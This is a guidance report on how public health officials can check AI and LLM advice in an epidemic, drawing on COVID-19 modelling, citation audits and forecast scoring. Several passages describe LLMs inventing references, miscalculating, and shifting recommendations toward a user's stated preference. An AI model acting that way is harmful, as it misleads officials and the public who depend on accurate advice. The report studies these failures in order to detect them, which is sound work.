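# How public health officials can vet AI recommendations they cannot judge for plausibility: lessons from COVID-19 epidemic models

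## Why officials sometimes cannot judge advice by whether it sounds right

In an epidemic, public health officials rely on advice to decide whether to close schools, limit gatherings or buy ventilators. During COVID-19, much of that advice came from computer models of the epidemic, and AI systems are now another source. Either source can give officials a detailed, confident recommendation that nobody making the decision knows enough to judge.

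Suppose a new respiratory virus reached a state three weeks ago. The state's health director asks a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, what to do. The LLM recommends closing every school for six weeks from Monday and gives four reasons: each infected person infects 2.5 others, children account for much of the spread, intensive care will be full in 19 days, and closing schools will cut transmission by 30%. The closure would make parents miss work and children miss a good part of a term, and the director has a weekend to decide.

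For familiar diseases, it is reasonable to check advice for plausibility. Most people would start this way, asking whether the claims fit what they already know, without testing them. Professional advice on AI also relies on this check. In an interview published by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), which represents US health agencies, the speaker left it to the professional to assess whether the patterns an AI system finds make sense. But for the director, the check can fail for three separate reasons: the pathogen is new, nobody sees the outcome of the choice not made, and well-written text doesn't show which parts are guesses.

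### Where the plausibility check fails

Kahneman, who was sceptical of expert intuition, and Klein, who admired it, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that whether intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the setting is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Fire commanders do well on both counts. After more than a decade of real and simulated fires, they usually think of one workable option and don't need to compare it with others. A health director may face only one pandemic in a career, which gives little chance to learn what sound advice looks like.

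Limited experience can mislead. Early in 2020, modellers lacked measurements of the new coronavirus, so they used values from SARS, which is caused by a related virus. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), data from China soon failed to match those values. The new disease was spreading about twice as fast, much of the spread happened before people had symptoms, and some patients seemed to stay infectious for two weeks after falling ill. Lauren Ancel Meyers, a modeller at the University of Texas, sent these findings to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and others in February. Meyers recalled that the general reply was that she must be wrong. Within days, more data from China confirmed her findings. The people who doubted her were specialists, and they had judged whether her findings were plausible by comparing them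 with what they knew.

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and virologists how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The median answer was 30,000, and the official count reached 75,346. The experts also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36% of the ranges did. The general public did worse, with a median of 20,000 and only 10% of ranges containing the answer. Expertise helped, but much less than the experts supposed. The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, and government advisers might have done better.

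Human judgement can still be useful in an epidemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three earlier studies that compared people with models in forecasting influenza and COVID-19. In all three, people tended to predict case numbers better, though the models' combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths beat the people's. But those people were making numerical forecasts that researchers could later score, which is different from reading someone else's argument and finding it coherent.

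The director never sees what would have happened under the other choice, and this problem is harder to overcome because more experience does not solve it. If the director closes the schools and the wave turns out small, the closure may have worked, or the wave might have been small anyway. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected up to half a million deaths in the UK and 2.2 million in the US if society did nothing. Governments and the public reacted, fewer people died that spring than the headline figures suggested, and critics called the model wrong. James McCaw, an epidemiologist at the University of Melbourne, told Quanta Magazine that the scenarios had terrified people into avoiding those outcomes. Similarly, CDC modellers published an upper bound of around 1 million deaths for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, and fewer than 12,000 people died.

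The modellers' defence may well be right in both cases, but the death toll alone cannot prove it, because an estimate that was far too high from the start would have left the same gap. An official who lives through several epidemics therefore remembers warnings and outcomes without learning which warnings were sound, and so lacks the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition depends on.

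Officials can also be impressed by the detail in a model and miss the assumption its result depends on. In 2020 the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov and their team built a model to plan the return of students to the University of Illinois. It covered how students study, eat and party, how well testing and isolation would work, and even how many virus particles someone gives off while yelling over the music in a bar. One week into the autumn term, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving. The projection depended on students staying in quarantine after testing positive, but some went to parties.

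The weak points in an LLM's answer are even harder to see. The figure of 2.5 in the director's case might come from a published estimate, an influenza study, or no source at all, and the sentence would read the same. The director can't judge the answer by how persuasive it feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel certain even after learning this.

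### What epidemic models do

An epidemic model is a simplified account of how an infection moves through a population. The simplest kind sorts people into compartments: susceptible, infected and recovered. Each day some people move from one to the next:

```
new infections per day = β × I × S / N
recoveries per day     = γ × I
```

Here S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected and N the whole population. β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Dividing the first line by the second gives the reproduction number, R = (β/γ) × (S/N), which is the average number of people each case infects at that point in the outbreak. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. COVID-19 models usually add an "exposed" compartment for people who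 have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Agent-based models, like the one at Illinois, simulate each person instead of using averages, which requires more data and assumptions.

If R is 2.5 and closing schools cuts transmission by 30%, R falls to 1.75 and the epidemic still grows. Starting from 100 infections, the sixth round of transmission brings about 24,400 new infections without the closure and about 2,900 with it. If the closure cuts transmission by only 10%, that round brings about 13,000. The case for closing schools therefore depends on numbers that the director cannot judge by feel. A model's good fit to past data does not show that these numbers are right either. The systems biologist Susanna Manrubia and her team matched Spain's past epidemic curve very closely, but their estimates of what came next diverged and sometimes contradicted each other.

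Models produce both forecasts and scenario projections, and readers constantly confuse them. A forecast gives the probability of what will happen, such as a 95% probability that hospital admissions next week will be between 800 and 1,300. Anyone can compare it with the outcome a week later. A scenario projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, such as schools staying open and behaviour not changing. If those assumptions fail, the outcome is little evidence of whether the projection was any good. The Imperial figures were a projection of this kind. Justin Lessler, an epidemiologist then at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that he always explains that scenario results are often right only to within a factor of ten, and that people take them for forecasts anyway. As worded, the statement in the director's case, "intensive care will be full in 19 days", could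 be either a forecast or a projection.

In a forecast hub, many teams submit forecasts in one format before the outcome is known. The organisers can then score every team on the same events and combine the submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble. The idea is that models built in different ways make different errors, some of which cancel out. Goldenfeld also saw comparing many models as a partial substitute for peer review, which is too slow for an epidemic. In the US, ensembles took longer to set up than Lessler thought they should have, but the hub that followed left a public record of each team's forecasts and how accurate they were. No comparable record exists for LLMs' advice on epidemics.

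### What AI advice is on offer, and who uses it

Chatbots are the most familiar source of AI recommendations. Anyone with a browser can ask one about school closures, and it will answer as readily as if the question were about spreadsheet formulas.

AI can also supply the forecasting model. Some machine-learning models find patterns in past epidemics with few or no equations for transmission, so they may predict poorly when the disease changes. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, give an example that repeats the SARS mistake, a model fitted so closely to past influenza seasons that it performs poorly in a new pandemic. More recently, researchers have used LLMs to build the models. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of LLM agents (LLMs that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps) that takes a question about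 an epidemic and does all the modelling with minimal human intervention. Its developers tried it on ten scenarios.

In two research systems, other LLM agents go on to propose policies. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) gives each region its own AI assistant. *EpiWorld* (2026) tests an agent's proposals in a simulated epidemic and leaves approval to human experts.

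It is hard to tell how much of this reaches real decisions. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) searched literature from January 2020 to July 2025 for accounts of public health teams in rich countries using AI. Of 5,400 records, 8 reports qualified: three on chatbots, two on symptom checking, two on summarising evidence and one on forecasting demand for health services. Most did not evaluate effectiveness robustly, and the search excluded outbreaks, so the findings do not cover the director's case. *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making* (Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues, 2026) did include emergencies, and found seven studies, all about COVID-19, among 13,239 records from 2014 to 2024. The tools included contact-tracing apps, a decision dashboard in Chile and software that screened vaccine papers in Canada.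 None of the seven studies covered an LLM that recommends policy, and three give little account of how the AI's output influenced what the government did.

Surveys find far more AI use than the literature does, mostly for more routine tasks. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports on a survey, published in 2026, of 105 trainees in Canadian, European and US programmes that prepare epidemiologists for outbreak work. Two thirds used AI on the job, and one in five had received training in it. Among the users, 91% used it to fix errors in their code and 75% to write code. The trainees answered in late 2024, so the figures are probably too low now.

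ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026) found that about a third of US state and territorial health agencies reported no AI use, while 30% used it for administration and 14% for disease surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling. Local use may be less formal. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% of the districts that answered a February 2026 survey knew of AI use among their staff, while 28% had a written policy and a third could not name anyone clearly responsible for decisions about AI. About half of Ohio's districts replied, and those more interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Still, these results suggest that AI advice will often enter an outbreak response through a staff member using a chatbot, well before the agency has chosen and tested a system for the purpose.

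### How far the comparison with COVID-19 models goes

There is so little evidence on LLM advice that this report relies heavily on evidence from COVID-19 models, which were hard to use for reasons that also apply to LLMs. Both produce estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well. Officials also consult both in a hurry. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues describe the start of an emergency as a time of severe information shortage, with many people clamouring for action. Finally, decisions often pass to governors and other elected officials who have no public health training and cannot check a model's differential equations or the inner workings of an LLM.

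Epidemic models and LLMs are less alike when someone else does the checking. An epidemic model's equations are written down and its authors are named, so outside specialists can examine it on the official's behalf. Epidemiologists did this with an early and influential model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They objected that it assumed American deaths would rise and fall along the same curve as in China and Italy, and the institute later revised the model and became more open about its methods. At Illinois, Goldenfeld could say which assumption had failed. An official can ask an LLM where its 30% came from, but the reply is more generated text and may not match how the LLM produced the figure. Systems like *EpidemIQs* fall in between, because a specialist can read the equations in the models they build, though no human modeller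 chose them.

LLMs also cover a wider range of questions than epidemic models do. A model of hospital admissions predicts only admissions, so its past scores help officials judge its next forecast. But an LLM will answer questions on any subject, and a good record of predicting next week's admissions is little evidence that its advice on schools is sound.

An LLM may also give a different answer when someone asks the same question again, because it normally picks its words partly at random. Some of the trainees in the CIDRAP article worried about whether they could reproduce AI-generated content. Human experts are inconsistent too, which makes them less accurate. Kahneman and Klein recount a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and then applied it to new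 patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, and the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. An LLM's inconsistency is easy to see, because the director's staff can ask it the school question fifty times and compare the answers, which would be impractical with an epidemiologist.

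## Splitting a recommendation into claims and checking those that can be checked now

Even when officials cannot judge a recommendation as a whole, one staff member may be able to check parts of it in an afternoon. To find those parts, officials have to split the recommendation into separate claims, because a single paragraph from an LLM can mix a published finding, a patient count, a guess about next month and an opinion about what matters.

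Take an invented county of 400,000 people where a new respiratory virus is spreading. The county's health officer asks an LLM with web search what to do, and gets this answer:

> Close all schools for four weeks from Monday. A 2022 review found that closing schools cuts transmission by 30%. The county has 60 people in hospital with the virus, up from 42 a week ago, so the number is doubling every seven days. At that rate, the 250 beds available for these patients will be full in two weeks. A closure would keep the number below 250. It would cost about $12 million in lost work, because 12,000 parents who earn $200 a day would have to stay at home. The benefits clearly outweigh the costs.

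For each sentence of the advice, the officer's staff can ask what observation would prove it wrong and when anyone could make that observation. This sorts it into six parts.

| Part of the advice | In the county's case | Check | Who can do it | When the verdict comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cited facts | A review found a 30% cut in transmission | Open the review and find the figure | Any member of staff; an epidemiologist to say whether it fits this virus | Minutes per citation |
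| Present state of the epidemic | 60 in hospital, up from 42; doubling every seven days; 250 beds | Ring the hospitals, date the counts, redo the sum | Staff with a spreadsheet | Minutes to hours |
| Forecast without the measure | Beds full in two weeks | Compare it with what happens | Whoever keeps the record of forecasts | Weeks, or never if the schools close |
| Effect of the measure | A closure keeps the number below 250 | Compare it with studies of past closures | Epidemiologists and outside reviewers | Never for certain; studies give a partial answer in days |
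| Costs | $12 million in lost work | Redo the sum and look for missing costs | Budget staff, schools, employers | Minutes for the sum, years for lost learning |
| Value judgement | The benefits outweigh the costs | None; officials have to weigh these themselves and defend the result | Officials who answer to the public | Never |

Staff should split any sentence that makes more than one claim. The sentence about beds contains both a count of beds and a forecast, and a phone call can settle only the count. Staff should also write down the assumptions that the advice depends on but doesn't state. Here, those are that children won't mix just as much outside school and that the hospitals can't open more beds. The advice also gives no reason for choosing four weeks over two.

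If the county closes its schools, it can no longer score most of the forecast, which assumed that schools would stay open. But with a virus like COVID-19, most people who enter hospital in the first week of a closure were infected before the schools closed, so the county can still score the forecast for that week.

### Tracing the citations

The review behind the 30% deserves attention first, because the case for closing schools depends on it. Choosing where to start matters more when the advice comes from a deep research agent, an LLM that runs many searches and then writes a long report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted an average of 113 web addresses per question from one of Google's agents. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than nine hours. Staff can save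 time by asking whether the recommendation would still follow without each claim. They then trace every citation for the claims it needs, and a random sample of the others. A clean sample is only weak reassurance, because even if 20 randomly chosen citations all pass, as many as 14% of the citations they were drawn from could still be bad (at 95% confidence).

Staff can start by opening the link. If it fails, they can search for the exact title, look through the journal issue's contents page, and try the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages that helps distinguish a page that has moved from one that never existed. Rao and colleagues classified failures this way and found that, across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. In a second test on three models, healthcare and medicine was among the worse fields, with failure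 rates of 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7% for GPT-5.1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program to test links, the share of broken links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. An agency could run such a program on every AI-generated document it receives.

A link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs write reports with citations and compared each claim with the page cited for it. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

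Those figures are probably somewhat too harsh. Another LLM did the judging, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The researchers' program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant only for the last one. Newer models have also come out since. Still, the gap between "on topic" and "supports the claim" is too large for these limitations to explain, and it grew with the amount of research, so a long list of sources is no reason to trust an answer more. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

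### Invented references in government health reports

Governments have already published health reports citing papers that do not exist. In May 2025 the US government released the first report of its Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, on chronic disease in children, with more than 500 citations. NOTUS reporters checked the citations for *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* and found seven sources that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes. Keyes said she had not written it, and the issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* given in the citation contained no such paper.

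Checking links and titles would not have caught other errors in the MAHA report. A passage on screen time and children's sleep cited a study of college students. The commission claimed that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but cited a review that had not looked at therapy. It also wrote that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009, while the study it cited had found an eightfold increase from 1995 to 2005. (If "eightfold" means eight times the earlier figure, the rise is 700%.) Somebody has to read the relevant passage in the cited paper to catch errors like these.

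The administration removed the seven references, called the problems minor citation and formatting errors, and said the report's substance had not changed. NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version. According to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*, the White House did not confirm that anyone had used AI, so the source of the invented papers remains uncertain.

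The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing the health service, and has admitted using some AI on it. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to. Deloitte used one of them to support a claim that paying staff incentives costs less than recruiting and training new employees. Martha MacLeod, who was listed as an author of that paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. Another citation had a working link to the right journal, but the linked article was about something else.

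Deloitte replied that AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations", as quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm stood by its recommendations and said that correcting the citations did not affect its findings. That may be true, but if a claim stays the same when its source is removed, it must rest on something else, and an official should ask what that is.

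A false citation does not make a claim false, either. Deloitte cited one of the missing papers to support the statement that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which hardly anyone would dispute. Staff should mark such a claim "unsupported" and can then look for a real source.

In both reports, the supposed authors included real researchers who had worked on similar subjects, which is a known pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from two older models. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, often by joining real authors' names to fictitious titles. Even an official who knows the field will recognise the name and find the title plausible, so the plausibility check fails here. The problem has continued since those models. In *Comparing AI chat tools and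 PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical tool, returned invented citations.

Newfoundland and Labrador has since changed its contracts. The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that companies bidding for government work must now say whether and how they intend to use AI, and that the province may audit that use. Deloitte's 2023 contract contained nothing about AI use. Officials can use these disclosures to see which documents most need this kind of check, but disclosure alone won't reveal a false reference.

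### Whether the figure fits this epidemic

Suppose the county's staff find the 30% figure in the 2022 review, but it comes from influenza outbreaks. The citation is accurate, but the figure may still be wrong for the new virus, because children may play a larger or smaller part in spreading it. The staff member who finds the figure should record the disease, place, age group and dates it comes from, and let an epidemiologist judge whether they are close enough to the county's outbreak.

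LLMs often make mistakes at this step. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on papers about dangerous pathogens, including Ebola, Lassa, SARS and Zika. The models had to extract figures such as the reproduction number and the share of patients who die, along with the population each figure described. The study compared the results with experts' records of the same papers using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's entries that were right with the share of the experts' entries that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on extracting epidemiological figures and between 0.60 and 0.72 on identifying whether a paper contained such figures, so an LLM may find the right paper but take the wrong number from it.

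Scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, have used LLMs for similar work on outbreak reports. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes their exploratory research, in which AI helped to gather scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review. The scientists want human oversight before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The centre's technical report from July, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, describes combining several LLMs to extract the information more reliably, and lists invented content and slow updating of knowledge among the remaining problems. A county can spend some of the time it saves comparing the important figures with the original reports.

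### Facts that come without a source

LLMs also state many facts without a citation, such as how long a patient should isolate. For an established disease, staff can check these against official guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK Health Security Agency, measured how often LLMs get such guidance right. It introduced a benchmark (a standard test) called PubHealthBench, with 8,090 questions drawn from 687 government documents. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones.

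The best of 24 models scored above 90%. People without public health training, who could use a search engine and were encouraged to spend no more than two minutes per question, scored 88%. But officials don't give a chatbot seven options to choose from. When the team removed the options from 760 of the questions and had the models answer in free text, the best score fell to 74%, from OpenAI's o1. GPT-4.5, which had the highest multiple-choice score, fell from 93% to 59%, and one small model fell from 81% to about 19%. The main faults were leaving out parts of the guidance or contradicting it, and o1's problematic answers were often about the timing of an intervention. The models also did better on guidance for the general public than on guidance for professionals, which is the kind a health officer needs. In free text, o1 scored 86% on public guidance and 70% on professional guidance.

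These scores are now a poor guide to how well the newest models would answer. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and Harris and colleagues gave them no search tools, which a chatbot today would normally have. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for LLMs, now includes PubHealthBench, so others can run it on newer models. *Medmarks* reports that the guidance was collected on 8 January 2025, and some of it will have changed since. The difference between the two formats is probably the more lasting lesson. A vendor who quotes a multiple-choice score has shown that a model can pick out the right advice, which is easier than producing it.

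Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the AI's advice about the county's virus is right. The test covers guidance that experts have already agreed on and published, and in the third week of a new epidemic there may be no such guidance yet.

### Redoing the sums and dating the data

The LLM's answer gives enough numbers for anyone to check its arithmetic. If the number of patients keeps growing at the same rate as in the past week, then:

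```
doubling time         = 7 × ln(2) / ln(60/42)      = 13.6 days
days until 250 in bed = 7 × ln(250/60) / ln(60/42) = 28 days
```

The LLM's figures of seven days and two weeks don't follow from the hospital counts, but the mistake is easy to miss because the two figures agree with each other. A correct calculation shows that the county has about four weeks before the beds are full, so it could use some of that time to get better evidence before closing anything.

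Varying the inputs also helps. If there were 55 people in hospital instead of 60, the beds would fill in 39 days, and with 65 they would fill in 22. A difference of five patients moves the date by 6 to 11 days, so two counts are weak evidence for any date. Staff should ask for the daily counts over several weeks.

The cost is also wrong. Four weeks of closure is 20 school days, and 12,000 parents losing $200 a day for 20 days would lose $48 million in total. The LLM's $12 million covers only one week. The answer also puts no value on the school that children would miss, which would total 1.2 million days if the county has 60,000 pupils.

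The numbers may also be out of date. An LLM without search has no information about events after its training data ends. One with search may find an old copy of a page, or a news story that repeats last week's count. Staff should write a date next to every figure about the epidemic, open the page it came from, and call the hospitals to check the most important ones. If the count of 60 patients is from last Monday and growth has continued, one of the county's four weeks has already passed.

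The latest figures bring a different problem. Hospitals and laboratories often report late, so the last few days of a series may look low only because some reports haven't arrived. If staff compare an incomplete week with a complete one, they will underestimate growth, and an LLM that reads the numbers off a public dashboard can make the same mistake. The agency's surveillance staff usually know how long the delay is.

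Scientific estimates also go out of date, especially early in an outbreak. In 2020, the values modellers had borrowed from SARS proved wrong within weeks. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* reports a warning from the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten that public health chatbots may have been trained on preliminary or outdated evidence. For each estimate about the virus, staff can check when the researchers collected their data, which may be months before they published.

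### Asking the same question again

Officials can also test an answer by asking the same question many times. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an LLM's earlier answers in a conversation influence its later ones. All attempts should use the same model and the same kind of account as the original advice. *Cases for Generative Artificial Intelligence Do's and Don'ts*, guidance by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control for its trainees, notes that free and paid accounts give answers of different quality.

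Suppose the county's staff ask the school question 50 times and the LLM recommends closing in 34 answers, or 68%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The officer saw only one answer and would have taken it for a firm recommendation, but the same question leads to different advice about a third of the time. Staff should also record the key numbers from each answer. If the estimated effect of closing schools is 30% in one answer, 10% in another and 45% in a third, the LLM has no good basis for any of them.

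Next, they change something that should not affect the recommendation. They can reorder the facts, write "28 days" for "four weeks", rename the county, or add that the officer would rather keep schools open. Suppose that adding the officer's preference reduces the number of answers that recommend closing from 34 of 50 to 21. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 times, so the preference is probably affecting the advice. A drop from 34 to 30 would not be good evidence of this, because chance often produces gaps of that size.

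Officials can also change a fact that should affect the recommendation and ask the LLM again. If the county had 2,500 free beds instead of 250, the case for closing schools on Monday would be much weaker. If the LLM still recommends closing them just as often, the number of beds probably had little to do with its advice, whatever reasons it gave.

PubHealthBench scores dropped when the answer options were removed, which shows how much the form of a question can matter. But asking again doesn't catch every error. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, each tool invented citations at about the same rate no matter how many times the researchers prompted it, at least in short conversations. An LLM that learned a wrong figure in training may also repeat it 50 times out of 50. So while inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a recommendation, getting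 the same answer each time is only a weak reason to trust it.

### What a clean result leaves open

By the evening, the county's staff have a much better document. It now has the beds filling in four weeks and the lost work costing $48 million, with a note that the 30% comes from influenza. But none of this shows that closing the schools would keep the number of patients below 250 or be worth the cost. Two people could accept every corrected figure and still disagree about closing the schools because one cares more about the lost schooling.

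The staff have also checked only what the LLM included. Its citations can all be real and accurate even if the answer leaves out studies that point the other way. Any single search will miss some of those studies. In the comparison with PubMed, the standard database of medical papers, PubMed found 31 relevant papers that all the AI tools missed, and Claude found 21 that PubMed and the other tools missed. So somebody should search separately for evidence against closing schools, using a database as well as an LLM.

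Checking some claims can make matters worse if it leads officials to trust the claims that weren't checked. An official who sees that the citations, bed count and arithmetic are correct may assume the whole recommendation is sound, even though nobody has checked the claim about what a closure would achieve. A summary such as "staff have verified this advice" makes that mistake more likely. It is safer to label each claim separately, with labels such as "sum corrected", "real source, different disease" or "not checked", and to keep the labels on the page the decision-maker sees. In the county's case, the claim that a closure would keep the number below 250 should be labeled "not checked".

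## How to score a forecast

The LLM predicted that the county's hospital beds would be full in two weeks, and the staff's corrected calculation gives four weeks. Nobody can check either forecast today, but in a month the staff will know how many patients there were and can calculate how far off each forecast was, provided they recorded the forecasts in the right form. After enough forecasts, the county's health officer can judge the next one by the track record instead of by whether it sounds right.

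In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which kept such records for the whole country. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from more than 90 teams. A county can follow the same steps with a spreadsheet.

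### Turning prose into a question

Nobody can score the sentence "the beds will likely be full in two weeks". "Likely" could mean 55% or 95%, so its author can claim to have been right whatever happens. "Full" could mean 250 patients, or no free bed in any hospital. If the staff put their own number on "likely", they will be scoring their reading of the sentence. It is better to go back to the LLM with a question that will have exactly one right answer:

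> How many patients with the virus will be in the county's hospitals at 8 a.m. on Monday 19 October, according to the state's hospital census as it stands four weeks later? Allow for any measures the county might take. Give a median, a range with a 50% chance of containing the number, and a range with a 95% chance.

The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The ranges are prediction intervals, and the outcome should be as likely to fall above each one as below it.

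The Hub likewise specified a quantity, a place and a date for each forecast, and its organisers said beforehand that they would score forecasts of deaths against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. For deaths and admissions, teams could give 23 values: a median and the ends of 11 intervals. The five values in the county's question are enough to calculate a score.

The sentence about measures lets the county score the forecast even if it closes the schools. The Hub also asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change, including changes in policy. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) reports that most models still relied on assumptions about policy and behaviour. An LLM may make such assumptions even when told not to, but the county can still treat its answer as a forecast and score it.

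For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be more than 250 patients on any day before November, the LLM should give a probability. The staff can score it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes the Hub's newer format, in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. A state agency can also ask an LLM for the same forecasts and compare them with those of dozens of expert teams.

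### Recording the answer before the outcome is known

The Hub stored forecasts in public files with time stamps, so anyone could verify when a team had made a forecast. A team had to submit within two days of the date on the forecast. The organisers accepted occasional late files until January 2021. After that, they accepted them only from new teams that could prove when they had made their forecasts and from teams correcting a software error. Teams making corrections had to state that they had used only data available at the original deadline, and the old version stayed on record.

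For an LLM, the staff should save the exact question, the full answer, the time, the model's name and version, and any data they gave it. Emailing the file to another office is an easy way to timestamp it. If the vendor replaces the model, the staff should start a new record, because the old scores are for a different model.

It is also easy to accidentally overstate an LLM's accuracy. Someone who asks the same question 20 times gets 20 forecasts, and one of them will probably look good afterwards. The Hub had a similar problem with teams that ran several models, so it made each team name one "primary" model in advance and evaluated only that one. An agency can likewise choose in advance one LLM, one wording of the question and one rule for combining repeated answers, such as taking the middle value of 20 runs for each of the five numbers.

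### Choosing a baseline

A score means little without something to compare it with. An error of 30 admissions may be excellent in a surge but poor in a quiet month. The score can be compared with that of the baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made in the same week.

The Hub's baseline took last week's count as its median and set the width of its intervals from past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that uses the same method, explains that every past rise also counts as an equal fall and that no value can go below zero. For example, a region might have admitted 200 patients last week, with half of its past weekly changes no larger than 40 and 95% no larger than 100. Its baseline would then have a median of 200, a 50% interval of 160 to 240 and a 95% interval of 100 to 300.

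While an epidemic is growing steadily, anyone who extends the county's recent trend will probably beat a baseline forecast of "same as last week". An adviser can therefore look skilful just by extending the trend, which a spreadsheet can do equally well.

*Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs and shows how much the choice matters. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the baseline, and none met all the researchers' criteria. *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* (Keyel and Kilpatrick, 2023) argues for using several baselines and calls the long-run average the lowest bar. A new virus has no long-run average, so a county could use "same as last week" and "same growth as last week". It should also score whatever forecast it would rely on without the AI,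 such as its own epidemiologist's. The staff have to choose all of these before they see any scores.

### The interval score and the WIS

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the scores that the Hub used. The interval score applies to one prediction interval:

```
interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the interval
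```

Here α is the probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, which is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome falls inside, the penalty is just the interval's width. If it falls outside, each admission by which it misses the interval adds 4 points to the penalty for a 50% interval and 40 points for a 95% interval.

The factor 2/α makes honesty the best strategy. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one admission always adds 1 penalty point, and it removes 40 whenever the outcome lies above the top. The change therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval should leave above it. An adviser who pretends to be more or less certain can expect a worse score. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

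The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the median and all the intervals. With K intervals, it is:

```
WIS = [ 1/2 × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score) ] / (K + 1/2)
```

A lower WIS is better, and it is in the same units as the forecast, here admissions. If an adviser gives a single number and no intervals, the WIS is the size of the error. The WIS remains the usual score in the field, and *EpiFlow (2026)*, a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard.

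Two AI advisers and the baseline now forecast the region's admissions for the coming week.

| | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
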